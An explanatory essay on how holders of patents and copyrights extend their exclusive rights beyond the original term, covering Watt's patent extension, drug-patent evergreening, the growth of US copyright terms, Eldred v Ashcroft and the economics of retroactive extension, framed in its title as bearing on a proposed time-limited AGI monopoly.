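# How Holders of Expiring Exclusive Rights Extend Their Terms, and What This Implies for an AGI Monopoly

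## What is a fixed-term exclusive right, and how can it outlast its term?

An exclusive right is a legal power to stop others from making, selling, copying or developing something. Governments usually grant it to a holder, which may be a person, company or consortium, for a fixed number of years, after which anyone may compete. Holders often keep rivals out for longer than the original term, and most of the evidence on how they do it comes from copyrights and drug patents. That evidence is also relevant to proposals to give a single developer a time-limited exclusive right to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful cognitive work.

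James Watt's steam engine patent is an early case. Engines of the 1760s cooled and reheated their main cylinder at every stroke, which wasted much of their fuel. Watt condensed the steam in a second vessel that stayed cold, so the cylinder could stay hot. His condenser cut coal use by two-thirds, according to the Science Museum's *James Watt and the separate condenser*. He patented it on 5 January 1769. *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt* (Johnson, 2016) recounts that the patent had the fourteen-year term usual at the time, and that by the mid-1770s Watt was claiming it had not paid him adequately and he needed more money to improve the engine. He petitioned Parliament, and in May 1775 he obtained a private Act, a statute for the benefit of a named person, which gave him the sole use of his engines for twenty-five years from that date. This extended his exclusive right from 1783 to 1800.

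Parliament had not extended a patent in this way for twenty-five years. Watt told his father that the bill had cost him "great Expence and anxiety" and that he could not have carried it without influential friends. The statesman Edmund Burke opposed the bill in private, most likely on behalf of constituents in Bristol, and wrote to one of them that amendments had removed most of his objections. Several histories say he attacked it in a speech against monopoly and lost the vote, but Johnson found no evidence of a speech, and the Commons never held a formal vote on the bill. In the same session Burke backed an extension of his friend Richard Champion's porcelain patent. General Conway, who did speak against Watt, obtained an extension of his own patent in 1795. Little of this looks like a contest over principle. Soon after Watt's success Parliament also passed *An Act for enlarging the term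 of letters patent* for Elizabeth Taylor, a Southampton widow with a patent on machinery for making ships' blocks.

*Against Intellectual Monopoly* (Boldrin and Levine, 2008) argues that the extension of Watt's patent held back better steam engines, especially the high-pressure engine. It estimates that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year afterwards. *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (Selgin and Turner, 2011) replies that high-pressure engines came late for other reasons, including a common belief that they were too dangerous. It argues that the patent may even have hastened them by pushing the engineer Richard Trevithick to invent around it.

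The horsepower figures cannot settle this, because a jump after 1800 would fit either account, and the lower figure is an average over the forty years from 1760, nine of them before Watt had a patent. A better test is whether Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton let other engine makers use the condenser. Boldrin and Levine quote an older judgement that the pair refused. Using new archival material, Bottomley (2021) concludes in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* that the pair went to court reluctantly and were eventually willing to grant licences, which weakens the claim that they deliberately blocked other engine makers.

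### The bargain behind a fixed term

Exclusive rights are usually justified as an exchange. Inventing or writing something can cost a great deal while copying it costs little, so a copier can undersell its creator. The government therefore lets the creator exclude rivals for a limited time and charge more than competition would allow. *Small Business Assistance*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applies this reasoning to medicines, explaining that the prospect of greater profit is meant to encourage new products. In return, the public gets the work, or the invention and a description of how it functions. When the term ends, the work or invention enters the public domain and anyone may use it.

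Versions of this exchange are much older than the steam engine. Bottomley's *The British Patent System During the Industrial Revolution 1700–1852* quotes a grant from Henry VI to John of Utynam, a glassmaker who intended to teach the king's subjects an art nobody had practised in England. Johnson transcribes Burke's notes for a speech on Champion's porcelain patent. Burke wrote that monopoly in the odious sense turns to private profit what was common before, whereas a patent obliges the inventor to reveal what had been private.

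Burke also argued that patents should expire because several people may well invent the same device independently, though he thought a perpetual right could be justified for books. If someone else would have found an invention ten years later, the patent lets the public have it ten years sooner, and any exclusion after that restricts something the public would have had anyway. No legislature can know how much sooner a patent brings each invention, so a single fixed term is a rough substitute.

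An extension granted midway through a patent's term increases the reward for an invention that already exists. Boldrin and Levine's main complaint about the Act of 1775 is that it could not encourage an invention Watt had already made. They add an estimate that his business had broken even by 1783, the year the original patent would have expired. The counterargument is that Watt's idea of 1765 was a principle, and that turning it into engines for sale took years of further spending, which the eight remaining years of protection might not have repaid. Bottomley calls the condenser an almost ideal illustration of how patents stimulate development and commercialisation.

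The reply has some merit, but it supports a shorter extension than Watt received. Serious production began in 1775, six years after the patent, yet Parliament extended the term by seventeen years.

Booksellers had tried a different argument a year earlier. In *Donaldson v Beckett* (1774), the House of Lords held that copyright existed only under statute, and so lasted only for the statutory period. Booksellers had bought rights in reliance on an earlier judgment more favourable to them, and they asked Parliament for another fourteen years so that they would not lose money they had invested in good faith. The Commons passed the bill, with Burke among its strongest supporters there, but the Lords rejected it at first reading. Unlike Watt, who had argued that he had not yet recovered his costs, the booksellers argued that they had paid for rights they expected to last. Any holder who has bought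 a right in that belief can make the same argument.

### Copyright, patents and regulatory exclusivity

Copyright is the right to stop others from copying a work such as a novel, a film or a piece of software. In most countries it arises automatically when the author writes or records the work, and no office examines whether the work deserves it. For most works by individual authors, copyright expires a fixed number of years after the author's death, which is seventy in the United States and the European Union.

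A patent is the right to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention. The inventor applies to a government office, which grants the patent if the application passes examination. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* gives the current US term as twenty years from the date of filing. The twenty years therefore start before the office has decided whether to grant the patent and, for a drug, usually long before anyone may sell it. Several patents can cover one drug. Those that the FDA accepts for listing include patents on the active ingredient, the formulation and a method of using the product. The patent on the active ingredient is called the primary patent, and patents on other features of the same drug are called secondary patents.

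Regulatory exclusivity is a period in which a drug regulator may not accept or approve a competing application. In the United States, the FDA administers it under separate statutes from those that govern patents. It starts when the agency approves the drug, which is about when sales can begin. A new chemical entity, roughly a drug whose active ingredient the agency has not approved before, gets five years, and a drug for a rare disease gets seven. A company can hold exclusivity without any patent, and it keeps the exclusivity if a court strikes down its patent.

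### Nominal and effective term

The nominal term of an exclusive right is the length of protection written in the law or contract. The effective term is the time from the first sale of a product to the first competing copy. Suppose a company files a patent on a drug in year 0, which gives it a nominal term of twenty years. Testing and regulatory review delay the first sale until year 12. The patent expires in year 20, but the first generic, a copy of a chemical drug, doesn't reach pharmacies until year 23. The effective term is therefore eleven years.

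The effective term is 23 − 12 = 11 years, eight under the patent and three after it. The company can complain that it had only eleven years of sales without competition from a copy, although the statutory patent term is twenty. A critic can complain that patients paid a monopoly price for three years after the patent ended in year 20. Both calculations are correct, and much of the dispute over drug patents comes from measuring against different dates. The problem is much smaller for novels, because a publisher can sell a novel soon after the author finishes it, so almost all of the nominal term is useful.

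The gap between year 20 and year 23 might be due to a secondary patent, an agreement with the generic maker, or a market so small that no rival hurried to prepare a copy, so the gap alone does not show that the company obstructed anyone. Regulatory exclusivity would not explain it, because the five years from approval in year 12 would end in year 17, while the patent is still in force. If approval had come in year 18, the exclusivity would have run to year 23 and covered the whole gap.

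The effective term also measures only when copies arrive, not how much business they take. Boldrin and Levine report that after 1800, when rival makers were free to use Watt's principle, Boulton and Watt kept up their prices for many years and received more orders than before. Buyers apparently trusted the original firm, and its competitors' cheaper engines were often worse.

### Five routes past expiry

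Holders have five main ways to keep entrants out beyond the date on which the original right would have let them in.

1. They persuade a legislature to lengthen the term, as Watt did in 1775 and as American copyright owners did in 1998, when Congress added twenty years to new and existing copyrights alike.
2. They claim compensation under a standing statute for time lost to testing and regulatory review, which in the United States means patent term restoration, a set formula that returns part of the lost period.
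3. They obtain further rights on the same product, typically secondary patents on a formulation, dose or device that expire later than the primary patent.
4. They qualify for a regulatory exclusivity that is still running when the patents end.
5. They delay entrants without any new right, for example by settling a lawsuit on terms that keep a generic off the market until an agreed date.

These routes differ in whose consent the holder needs. A new statute requires a legislative majority and invites public opposition. A secondary patent requires only a patent office's approval, and patent term restoration follows rules that a legislature set years before the product existed. A holder who delays a rival needs no official's permission in advance, although a court or competition authority may object later. Holders can also combine these routes, so a single drug can have a primary patent with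 a restored term, several secondary patents and a period of regulatory exclusivity.

Critics of the drug industry call much of this "evergreening", while companies prefer "life-cycle management". "Evergreening" has no settled meaning. The Center for the Protection of Intellectual Property at George Mason University (CPIP, 2018) summarises a survey by Kristina Acri, Mark Schultz and David Lund of legal, academic, trade and popular writing that uses the term. The three researchers found it applied to seven different things, including additional patents, the restoration of lost patent time, regulatory exclusivity, marketing practices and settlements with generic companies. Their list does not include new legislation of the kind Watt obtained. They conclude that the term obscures more than it explains, that most of the practices are policies working as intended, and that only a few situations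 involving regulatory requirements could plausibly count as a problem.

Their point about vocabulary is sound, because a word that covers both statutory compensation for lost time and a private deal with a competitor cannot help anyone judge either. Their defence of the practices needs more caution, because it comes from a centre's account of its own scholars' work and because a practice can comply with a statute and still do the public more harm than good. A later post from the IP Policy Institute at the University of Akron, *Professors Erika Lietzan and Kristina Acri Argue That Current Data Do Not Support Evergreening Allegations* (2023), shifts the dispute from the word to the data, where it is easier to test. In the sections below, "evergreening" means only prolonging protection by adding rights to an existing product, and implies nothing about whether a given addition is lawful or deserved.

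## How did copyright grow from 14 years to life plus 70?

Watt obtained his extra years through a private Act. American copyright terms grew mostly through general statutes that lengthened the term for both new works and copyrights already in force. The US Constitution allows Congress to grant authors exclusive rights for "limited Times" but does not specify a number of years.

### Renewable terms, 1790 to 1909

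The first federal copyright statute, *An Act for the encouragement of learning*, became law on 31 May 1790. It protected maps, charts and books for fourteen years. An author still alive when that term ended could get another fourteen years by recording the title again, for a maximum of twenty-eight. The term ran from the day a court clerk first recorded the title, although the US Supreme Court's *Eldred v Ashcroft* (2003), the leading case on copyright extension, counts it from publication. The statute also covered books already in print.

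*An Act to amend the several acts respecting copy rights* (U.S. Congress, 3 February 1831) doubled the first term to twenty-eight years and left the second at fourteen, for a maximum of forty-two. An author's widow or children could now claim the second term. The act also extended the first term of unexpired copyrights to twenty-eight years. The copyright on a book recorded in 1820 would have ended in 1834, or in 1848 if the author lived to renew it. The act moved these dates to 1848, or 1862 with renewal.

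A longer term abroad played a part even then. Primary Sources of Copyright, an archive of historical documents with commentary, says that the lexicographer Noah Webster visited England in 1825 and learned that Parliament had lengthened the British term in 1814. The United States still had the two fourteen-year terms it had borrowed from an older English law.

The House Judiciary Committee argued that an author had a perpetual natural right to the fruits of his labour. The Supreme Court rejected that theory three years later in *Wheaton v Peters*, holding that Congress had created the right in 1790. Representative Huntington argued more simply that it was unfair for an author who had sold his work a week before the new Act to be worse off than one who sold his the day after. The same argument would also support any later extension, because some author will always have published just before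 it.

The Act of 4 March 1909 kept the first term of twenty-eight years and lengthened the renewal term to twenty-eight as well. Copyright could now last fifty-six years from publication, and existing copyrights again received the longer term.

### Nine temporary extensions, 1962 to 1974

By the early 1960s Congress was working on a complete revision of copyright law. Renewed copyrights from 1906 were reaching their fifty-sixth year and would have expired before any longer term in the new law could apply to them. On 19 September 1962 Congress extended all renewed copyrights that were about to expire, keeping them in force until the end of 1965.

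The revision took far longer than that. Notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* list eight more statutes, which moved the date to the end of 1967, 1968, 1969, 1970, 1971, 1972, 1974 and finally 1976. *Renewal Term Extensions under the 1909 Copyright Act*, a committee report on the second statute, described it as a "general interim suspension of copyright expirations". The fifth passed on 16 December 1969, fifteen days before the fourth ran out. The ninth was part of a larger bill that also increased the penalties for piracy, according to a House Judiciary Committee report of December 1974.

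The U.S. Copyright Office's *Extension of Copyright Terms* gives the example of a work copyrighted on 5 October 1907. Its renewed copyright would have ended on 5 October 1963. The nine temporary statutes extended it to the end of 1976, and the finished revision then extended it to the end of 1982.

Whether Congress seems to extend copyright habitually depends on how one counts these statutes. Critics of the 1998 Act usually spoke of eleven extensions, which is correct for the years from 1962. The Supreme Court counted four major ones (1831, 1909, 1976 and 1998) and accepted the government's description of the other nine as placeholders. That description is fair as to their purpose, but the placeholders also meant that copyright owners lost nothing while Congress deliberated for fourteen years, and only the public lost from the delay.

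### The Acts of 1976 and 1998

The Copyright Act of 1976 took effect on 1 January 1978. For new works by named authors, it replaced the renewable terms with a single term ending fifty years after the author's death, the standard of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Anonymous works and works made for hire (mostly works that employees create for their employer) were protected for seventy-five years from publication or a hundred from creation, whichever ended first. Published works already under copyright received seventy-five years from publication instead of fifty-six. The act also made all copyrights expire on 31 December of their final year.

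The Copyright Term Extension Act became law on 27 October 1998 and is named after Sonny Bono, a singer and congressman who had died that January. It added twenty years to all these terms, giving life plus seventy years for named authors and ninety-five years from publication for most older works.

The table below shows when copyright would have ended on a book from April 1923 and on Disney's 1928 cartoon *Steamboat Willie*, in which Mickey Mouse first appeared on screen. The dates assume that the owner renewed the copyright after twenty-eight years, as the 1909 Act required.

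| Law in force | Book of 10 April 1923 | *Steamboat Willie* (1928) |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 Act: 56 years | 10 April 1979 | 1984 |
| 1976 Act: 75 years | 31 December 1998 | 31 December 2003 |
| 1998 Act: 95 years | 31 December 2018 | 31 December 2023 |

The book's copyright had sixty-five days left when the 1998 Act became law. A book published in December 1922 had entered the public domain ten months earlier, and the Act did not restore its copyright.

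Together, these statutes kept renewed copyrights from expiring between September 1962 and the end of 1981, and again from 1998 until the end of 2018. Unrenewed copyrights still expired during the first period, because the temporary statutes covered only renewed ones.

### How the 1998 Act passed

Supporters of the longer term pointed mainly to Europe. A 1993 directive required European Union members to protect works for the author's life plus seventy years, and to deny the longer term to works from any country that did not offer it too. American works therefore stood to lose protection in Europe twenty years before European ones. Marybeth Peters, then head of the Copyright Office, told a 1995 House hearing that life plus seventy was proposed because Europe had chosen it.

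In *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, Justice Stephen Breyer (2003) later found that American and European terms matched only for works that named authors had created since 1978. American works made for hire received ninety-five years, while European law gave comparable works anything from fifty years to life plus seventy. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted uniform terms for their own sake, but a weaker one to the commercial argument, because a longer American term could preserve an old song's European royalties even if the two terms did not match exactly. Breyer answered the commercial argument on legal grounds. He treated higher foreign earnings as a trade objective and found nothing in the Copyright Clause that allowed Congress to lengthen a monopoly solely to obtain them.

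Members of Congress also argued that people were living longer and having children later, so fifty years of protection after an author's death might no longer provide for the author's children and grandchildren. They added that owners of old films might restore them if they could still profit from them. Bob Dylan, Don Henley, Carlos Santana and Quincy Jones testified that copyright encouraged artists to create. Some supporters wanted more than twenty extra years. The Songwriters Guild suggested a perpetual term, and Representative Mary Bono told the House that her late husband had wanted copyright to last forever.

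The best-known figure for political contributions comes from a critic, Sprigman (2002), who reports in *The Mouse That Ate the Public Domain* that Disney and its allies gave more than $6.3 million in 1997–98. He attributes the number to the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks campaign money. The total covers film studios, music companies and political action committees with many interests in Washington, so it doesn't show what any of them spent on this bill. Sprigman wrote only that the money "perhaps" prompted Congress to act.

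Both houses passed the final bill in October 1998 without a recorded vote. The people who would have gained from expiry were scattered, and many could not have known that they would one day want to reprint a particular novel or perform a particular song. A few academics objected. Breyer cited a statement in the hearing record by the law professor Jerome Reichman for the view that Europe's longer term reflected the politics of building the European Union. Restaurants and small businesses were organised, but they objected to the royalties they paid for playing radio and television music on their premises. Title II of the Act exempted many of them, which left them little reason to fight the longer term.

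Opponents became better organised after the law passed. Before the Supreme Court heard the challenge in 2002, law librarians, the College Art Association, the National Writers Union and the Internet Archive filed briefs against the extension. Hal Roach Studios, a film company, also filed one, arguing that longer copyrights would hinder the preservation of old films.

### Disney's part

Opponents nicknamed the statute the Mickey Mouse Protection Act, and according to a popular story, Congress lengthens copyright whenever Mickey is about to enter the public domain. The story has some basis in fact. Disney had a valuable copyright due to expire in 2003, and Sprigman writes that its representatives came to Washington in 1998 to ask for help. In the House debate, Representative Foley mentioned Disney alongside Sony and the music-licensing organisation BMI when he spoke about the bill's importance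 to the creative industries. *Court Upholds Copyright Extension*, a press report on the Supreme Court's decision, quotes a Disney statement welcoming it.

The dates do not fit the rest of the story about Disney. The nine temporary statutes extended copyrights on works from 1906 to 1920, before Mickey existed. The 1976 Act did extend Mickey's copyright, but it came eight years before that copyright would have expired, followed a revision process that began before 1962, and took its basic term from the Berne Convention. In 1998 other owners faced much earlier deadlines than Disney. George Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue*, for which United Airlines had to pay $500,000 according to Breyer, dates from 1924 and would have entered the public domain at the start of 2000. Disney plainly had a stake in the bill and was active in the coalition, but songwriters and music publishers had at least as much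 reason to press for it and might well have obtained it without Disney.

### *Eldred v Ashcroft*

Eric Eldred ran Eldritch Press, which put public-domain books online for free. In 1999 he and several other people and businesses that used such works sued to overturn the extension. They accepted that life plus seventy was a "limited" time for a new work and objected only to the added years for existing copyrights.

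The petitioners in Eldred v. Ashcroft argued that the word "limited" in the Constitution's Copyright Clause fixed a copyright's term when it began, so Congress could not extend it afterwards. Otherwise, they argued, Congress could create a perpetual copyright in instalments by adding twenty years whenever the previous twenty were about to run out. They also argued that copyright is justified as an exchange for writing the work, and an author who has already written the book gives nothing in return for an extension.

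The Supreme Court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two on 15 January 2003. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that "limited" means confined within bounds, and that a period can have bounds even if they can be changed. Congress had applied every general extension since 1831 to existing copyrights, so she reasoned that an author could expect the original exchange to include the current term plus any extension passed while it lasted. She noted that standard publishing contracts already transferred future extensions along with the copyright. The majority then asked only whether Congress had acted rationally, and held that matching Europe was a rational purpose.

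The majority answered the objection about repeated extensions by saying that the case did not involve perpetual copyright. It reasoned that the 1998 Act set an end date, the committee reports disclaimed any intention to make copyright permanent, and the challengers had not shown how this extension differed in kind from those of 1831, 1909 and 1976.

Both sides also argued from the history of patents, since Congress had often extended individual patents, as Parliament did for Watt. The inventor Oliver Evans's patent on flour-milling machinery expired in January 1805. He told Congress that fourteen years had been too short and that he had spent his profits on improving the steam engine. Congress refused him several times before reviving the patent for another fourteen years in January 1808. Thomas Jefferson signed the extension as president, and James Madison, who had drafted the words "limited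 Times", issued the extended patent as secretary of state. The majority treated such statutes as evidence that the founders' generation saw no constitutional obstacle to extending existing terms.

Justice John Paul Stevens reached the opposite conclusion in his dissent. Congress helped about seventy-five patents through private bills between 1790 and 1875, but at least fifty-six of them had already expired, and he thought reviving an expired patent was plainly unconstitutional. In his view, a practice that included so many invalid acts could not prove that the seemingly valid ones were lawful.

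His main argument was about fairness to the public. He argued that everyone would think it unjust if Congress shortened a patent after the inventor had disclosed the invention, and that people who had planned to use a work when its term expired deserved the same protection against an extension. Authors, in his view, had already received everything they were promised when they created the work. He warned that the majority's reasoning would let Congress extend existing monopolies forever. He proposed banning retroactive extensions, which would prevent perpetual copyright without requiring judges to decide how many years are too many.

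Stevens weakened his case by writing, incorrectly, that only the works of 1923 had entered the public domain in the previous eighty years. The Copyright Office's dates show that copyrights on works from 1907 to 1922 had expired year by year from the end of 1982 to the end of 1997, and that works from 1923 were still under copyright when he wrote.

Breyer went further than the challengers and would have struck down the longer term for new works as well. Using a formula from a brief by a group of economists, he calculated that the new term was worth 99.8 per cent of a perpetual one, which made it "virtually perpetual" economically. He found no serious public benefit to offset this. The majority replied that by the same method the 1976 term was worth 99.4 per cent and even the 1831 term 94.1 per cent, so his test would condemn almost the entire history of American copyright. This is a strong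 objection to using the percentage as a legal test, but it does not answer his economic point, because the older terms may also have been longer than authors needed.

The dissenters had the stronger argument on repeated extension. The majority relied on finding no sign that Congress was trying to evade the limit, but a legislature that wanted perpetual copyright would never have to admit it. It could pass a modest extension every twenty years, cite a new foreign law or longer lifespans each time, and meet all the Court's requirements. The Court's best defence was that a ban on retroactive extension would have cast doubt on the 1976 Act, which businesses had relied on for a quarter of a century. Stevens answered that a court could protect reliance on the older statutes and still strike down one that opponents had challenged almost from the start.

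For a few years, a distinction remained between extending an existing copyright and restoring one that had lapsed. *Eldred Golan and their Aftermath* (2024) points out that the 1998 Act took nothing out of the public domain. But an earlier statute had removed certain foreign works from it, restoring from 1 January 1996 copyrights that had lapsed because their owners had not complied with American formalities. The Supreme Court upheld that statute in *Golan v Holder* (2012), again in an opinion by Ginsburg. After these two decisions, a holder who persuades Congress to extend a term is unlikely to lose the extension to a challenge under the Copyright Clause.

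### Longer terms through trade agreements

The restored copyrights came from the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization. Trade agreements have since spread life plus seventy to countries whose legislatures were in no hurry to adopt it. These agreements work more directly than the European directive, which exposed foreign authors to a shorter term in Europe but left their governments to decide whether to respond. In a trade agreement, a government promises to lengthen its term in return for something else it wants, such as access for its farm exports.

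In 2015, copyright in Japan, Canada and New Zealand lasted for the author's life plus fifty years. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which twelve countries signed in 2016, would have required life plus seventy. The United States withdrew in 2017, and the remaining eleven members suspended the requirement. Japan extended its term to life plus seventy anyway on 30 December 2018. Its agreement with the European Union, which also called for seventy years, took effect a few weeks later.

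Canada accepted life plus seventy in the agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement, and changed its law in 2022. Works whose copyright had already expired there remained free to use. The works of authors who died in 1972 were the first to gain the extra twenty years, so they will not enter the Canadian public domain until January 2043. Abramovitch (2026) notes that no new works entered it in 2026, while works from 1930 entered the public domain in the United States.

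New Zealand has promised the European Union that it will add twenty years to its copyright term by 2028, and has made Britain a similar promise with a later deadline. It had not yet made the change when 2026 began. Wikipedia's *2026 in public domain* still lists it among the countries where copyright expires fifty years after the author's death.

These agreements set a minimum term but no maximum. A country may lengthen copyright, but it cannot return to life plus fifty without breaking or renegotiating the agreement. The agreements also make the term harder to shorten in the United States, because Congress would have to renegotiate commitments that American negotiators had asked other countries to make.

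### Why copyrights began to expire again in 2019

Congress passed no general extension in 2018, and works from 1923 entered the American public domain on 1 January 2019. They included the silent film *The Ten Commandments*, comedies with Charlie Chaplin and Buster Keaton, and the song "Charleston", according to a Duke University list reproduced by the copyright blogger Currier. *Steamboat Willie* followed on 1 January 2024, although Disney still has trademarks in Mickey Mouse and copyrights in his later versions.

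Many people expected another lobbying campaign as Mickey's new expiry date approached. *An Attorney's Bread and Butter or Blood and Honey* argues that corporate lobbying diminished because trademarks, branding and cultural relevance preserve a character's value after its copyright ends. This is plausible for Disney, which sells toys and theme-park tickets under Mickey's name. It is a much weaker explanation for owners of old songs or novels, whose income depends almost entirely on copyright.

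The case for a further extension was also weaker than it had been in 1998, when supporters could argue that the European Union had already lengthened its term and would penalise American works until Congress did the same. By 2018 the United States had matched Europe's basic term and exceeded it for many corporate works. The European Union had not gone beyond life plus seventy years, so supporters of an extension would have needed a new justification.

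Another extension in 2018 would also have met more resistance. Libraries and digital archives had become used to working together, and in January 2012 a mass online protest, which Wikipedia joined by closing its English site for a day, had stopped two copyright-enforcement bills that the film and music industries supported. *Celebrating the Public Domain* describes how, in 2010, when no copyrights on published works were expiring, Duke's Center for the Study of the Public Domain began publishing an article every New Year to show readers what they would have been free to use under the older law. A lobbyist in 2018 would have had to ask Congress to withhold particular well-known works that people expected to be free to use within months.

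It is hard to say how much each of these reasons contributed, because there are few documents about a campaign that never took place. The political mood had changed by 2022, when Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting the term back to fifty-six years and openly targeted Disney. His bill failed too. Copyrights on another year's works have expired every January since 2019, and by January 2026 the books, films, songs and art published through 1930 were in the American public domain. Works from 1931 are due to follow at the end of 2026, and no bill to prevent this appears to have advanced.

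## What does extending an existing copyright cost and bring?

Twenty more years of copyright are worth almost nothing to someone starting a novel but can be worth a fortune to the owner of an old song that still earns royalties. *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002), a brief that seventeen economists submitted to the Supreme Court in support of Eric Eldred, contains the calculation from which both results follow. It also supplied the formula behind Justice Breyer's claim that the new term was virtually perpetual. The economists included five winners of the Nobel prize in economics, among them Kenneth Arrow and Milton Friedman, whose politics differed widely.

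### Twenty years seen from creation

A dollar that arrives later is worth less than a dollar today, because a smaller sum invested now would grow to a dollar by then. At an interest rate r, a dollar due in n years has a present value of 1/(1 + r)^n. The economists used a rate of 7 per cent after inflation. At that rate, a dollar due next year is worth about 93 cents now, and one due in eighty years is worth less than half a cent.

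They imagined an author who writes a book and lives for another thirty years. Before the 1998 Act, the author and then the heirs would have collected royalties for eighty years, and the Act extended this to a hundred. If the book earns a dollar every year, the first eighty years of royalties are worth $14.22 on the day the author finishes it. Years 81 to 100 add $0.047, an increase of 0.33 per cent. Making the copyright perpetual would add another 0.12 per cent to the value of the hundred-year term. An author who was sure Congress would keep extending copyright forever would therefore have hardly any more reason to write than one who expected no further extension.

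The result depends heavily on the interest rate. The twenty extra years add 1.28 per cent to the present value of the royalties at a rate of 5 per cent, and 0.04 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent. At 3 per cent, a rate the economists did not use, the same formula gives 4.6 per cent, which is no longer negligible. But 3 per cent is probably too low, because royalties are a risky income. The formula also assumes constant revenue, which overstates the extension's value because most works lose their commercial value within a few years.

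### The same twenty years seen from expiry

Now suppose that eighty years have passed, the book still earns a dollar a year and the old term is about to end. The extra royalties would start next year. At 7 per cent they are worth $10.59, roughly three-quarters of what the entire original term was worth when the author finished the book. The same twenty dollars are worth about 224 times what they were worth then, because they are eighty years closer and a sum earning 7 per cent interest grows by that factor in eighty years.

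| Interest rate | Years 1–80, valued at creation | Years 81–100, valued at creation | Years 81–100, valued at the end of year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19.60 | $0.25 | $12.46 |
| 7% | $14.22 | $0.047 | $10.59 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $0.004 | $8.51 |

The values at creation come from the economists' brief, and the last column applies the same formula at the later date. For a song that earns $100,000 every year, the twenty-year extension is worth about $4,700 when the composer writes it and about $1.06 million when the copyright is about to end. Spending $50,000 to lobby for the extension would therefore make sense at the later date but not at the earlier one.

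The change is even larger in practice, because a new author has to allow for the likelihood that the work will be forgotten in eighty years, while the eventual owner can know whether anyone still wants it. The economists cite a study which found that owners renewed fewer than 15 per cent of copyrights under the old law, although renewal cost only a few dollars. A congressional study of a sample of renewed copyrights found that 11 per cent of those on books and 26 per cent of those on films still had commercial value in 1998.

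This explains why holders press for an extension late in the term. In *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, Liebowitz and Margolis (2004) criticise the economists' brief on most points but observe that both sides of the fight over the 1998 Act had interests in old works. They note that these interests were worth pursuing because their value did not have to be discounted over seventy or a hundred years. The copyright owners of Dr Seuss's books, *Charlotte's Web* and the *Madeline* series supported the extension in the Supreme Court.

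### What the public pays

Extending a copyright that is about to expire costs the public the most and brings no new book in return. A copyright owner can charge well above the cost of printing one more copy, so some readers who would have paid that cost go without the book. Economists call the value of these missed purchases a deadweight loss. Akerlof and colleagues apply the factor of 224 to this loss, because it is that many times larger in present value if it begins today than if it begins in eighty years. Readers who do buy the book also pay the owner more than they otherwise would. Akerlof and colleagues count this extra payment as a transfer when they measure efficiency and as a further loss when they consider readers alone.

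Old works are also raw material for new ones. A documentary maker may need dozens of film clips, each with a different owner, and some owners may be impossible to trace. Searching and bargaining cost money even if every owner eventually agrees, and any owner can refuse.

The economists argue that the windfall gives owners no added reason to make new films or books. A studio already has reason to finance every project it expects to be profitable, borrowing if necessary, and extra cash does not make an unprofitable project profitable. They allow an exception for a poor artist who cannot borrow, though such an artist is unlikely to own a copyright old enough to benefit.

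### The case for extending old copyrights

Liebowitz and Margolis agree that extending an existing copyright cannot encourage the creation of a work that already exists. For new works, they object that the brief measures what authors receive rather than how authors respond. If many would-be authors find writing almost worthwhile, a tiny rise in royalties could lead to many more books, which readers would enjoy immediately, not in eighty years. They also argue that the few books that earn most of the money when new tend to stay valuable for decades, so distant royalties matter more for these books than for the average book.

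The logic is correct, and the brief does skip this step. But a rise of a third of one per cent would have much effect only if unusually many authors were on the verge of writing, and Liebowitz and Margolis admit that nobody has the data to say whether that is the case.

Defenders of retroactive extension argue that it encourages owners to look after existing works. The economist William Landes and the judge Richard Posner argued in *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright* (2003) that nobody may have enough reason to maintain and promote a work without an owner. A publisher who advertises an old novel in the public domain shares the resulting sales with every rival edition. The House report on the 1998 Act used this argument, and the Supreme Court accepted it as a rational reason for the extension.

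The argument for exclusive rights has some support in history. *Property Rights and the Efficient Exploitation of Copyrighted Works* (Heald 2008) recounts that American law gave English authors no copyright until 1891. American publishers raced to print the newest English novels, and setting type was so expensive that a publisher who came second could lose the whole investment. A small group of publishers eventually divided the English authors among themselves and did not print each other's. This is good evidence that exclusive rights can help when copying is expensive, but weaker evidence that they help when someone can scan a novel in an afternoon.

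Liebowitz and Margolis add that people can overuse a work, even though one person's reading does not use up another's copy. The film of *The Grinch* cost more than $125 million, and they ask how it would have fared if the character had appeared in cigarette advertisements or pornography just before its release. People can also enjoy a picture they see occasionally but tire of it when it is on every telephone pole. Akerlof and colleagues had already answered part of this by noting that trademark law protects investment in a brand and that a new translation has its own copyright. Studios also make expensive films from public-domain stories, as Liebowitz and Margolis concede. They say that only evidence can show whether owners manage old works better than open access does.

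Members of Congress have repeatedly defended retroactive extension as fair, as Representative Huntington did in 1831. Fairness between old and new works justifies giving both the same term, but not a longer one, since Congress could also treat them equally by extending neither.

### Books on either side of 1923

The 1998 Act made it possible to test the argument about investment. Novels from 1922 had just lost their copyright, while renewed novels from 1923 kept theirs for another twenty years. The novelists could not have foreseen this difference, so researchers can compare similar books with and without a copyright owner.

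Heald compared 166 bestselling novels from 1913–22, all in the public domain, with 168 from 1923–32 that were still under copyright, using *Books in Print*, a trade directory of publishers' editions. Until about 2001, similar shares of the two groups were in print. By 2006, 98 per cent of the public-domain novels were in print, compared with 74 per cent of the copyrighted ones. An average of 6.3 publishers offered each public-domain title, compared with 3.2 for each copyrighted one. Heald thought that cheap scanning had let publishers meet the small demand for forgotten books as long as they owed no royalty.

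Heald also chose the twenty most enduring novels from each period, since an owner's care should matter most for these. The cheapest edition cost $4.45 on average for the public-domain novels and $8.05 for the copyrighted ones. Eight bookshops stocked 86 per cent of the copyrighted novels and 80 per cent of the public-domain ones.

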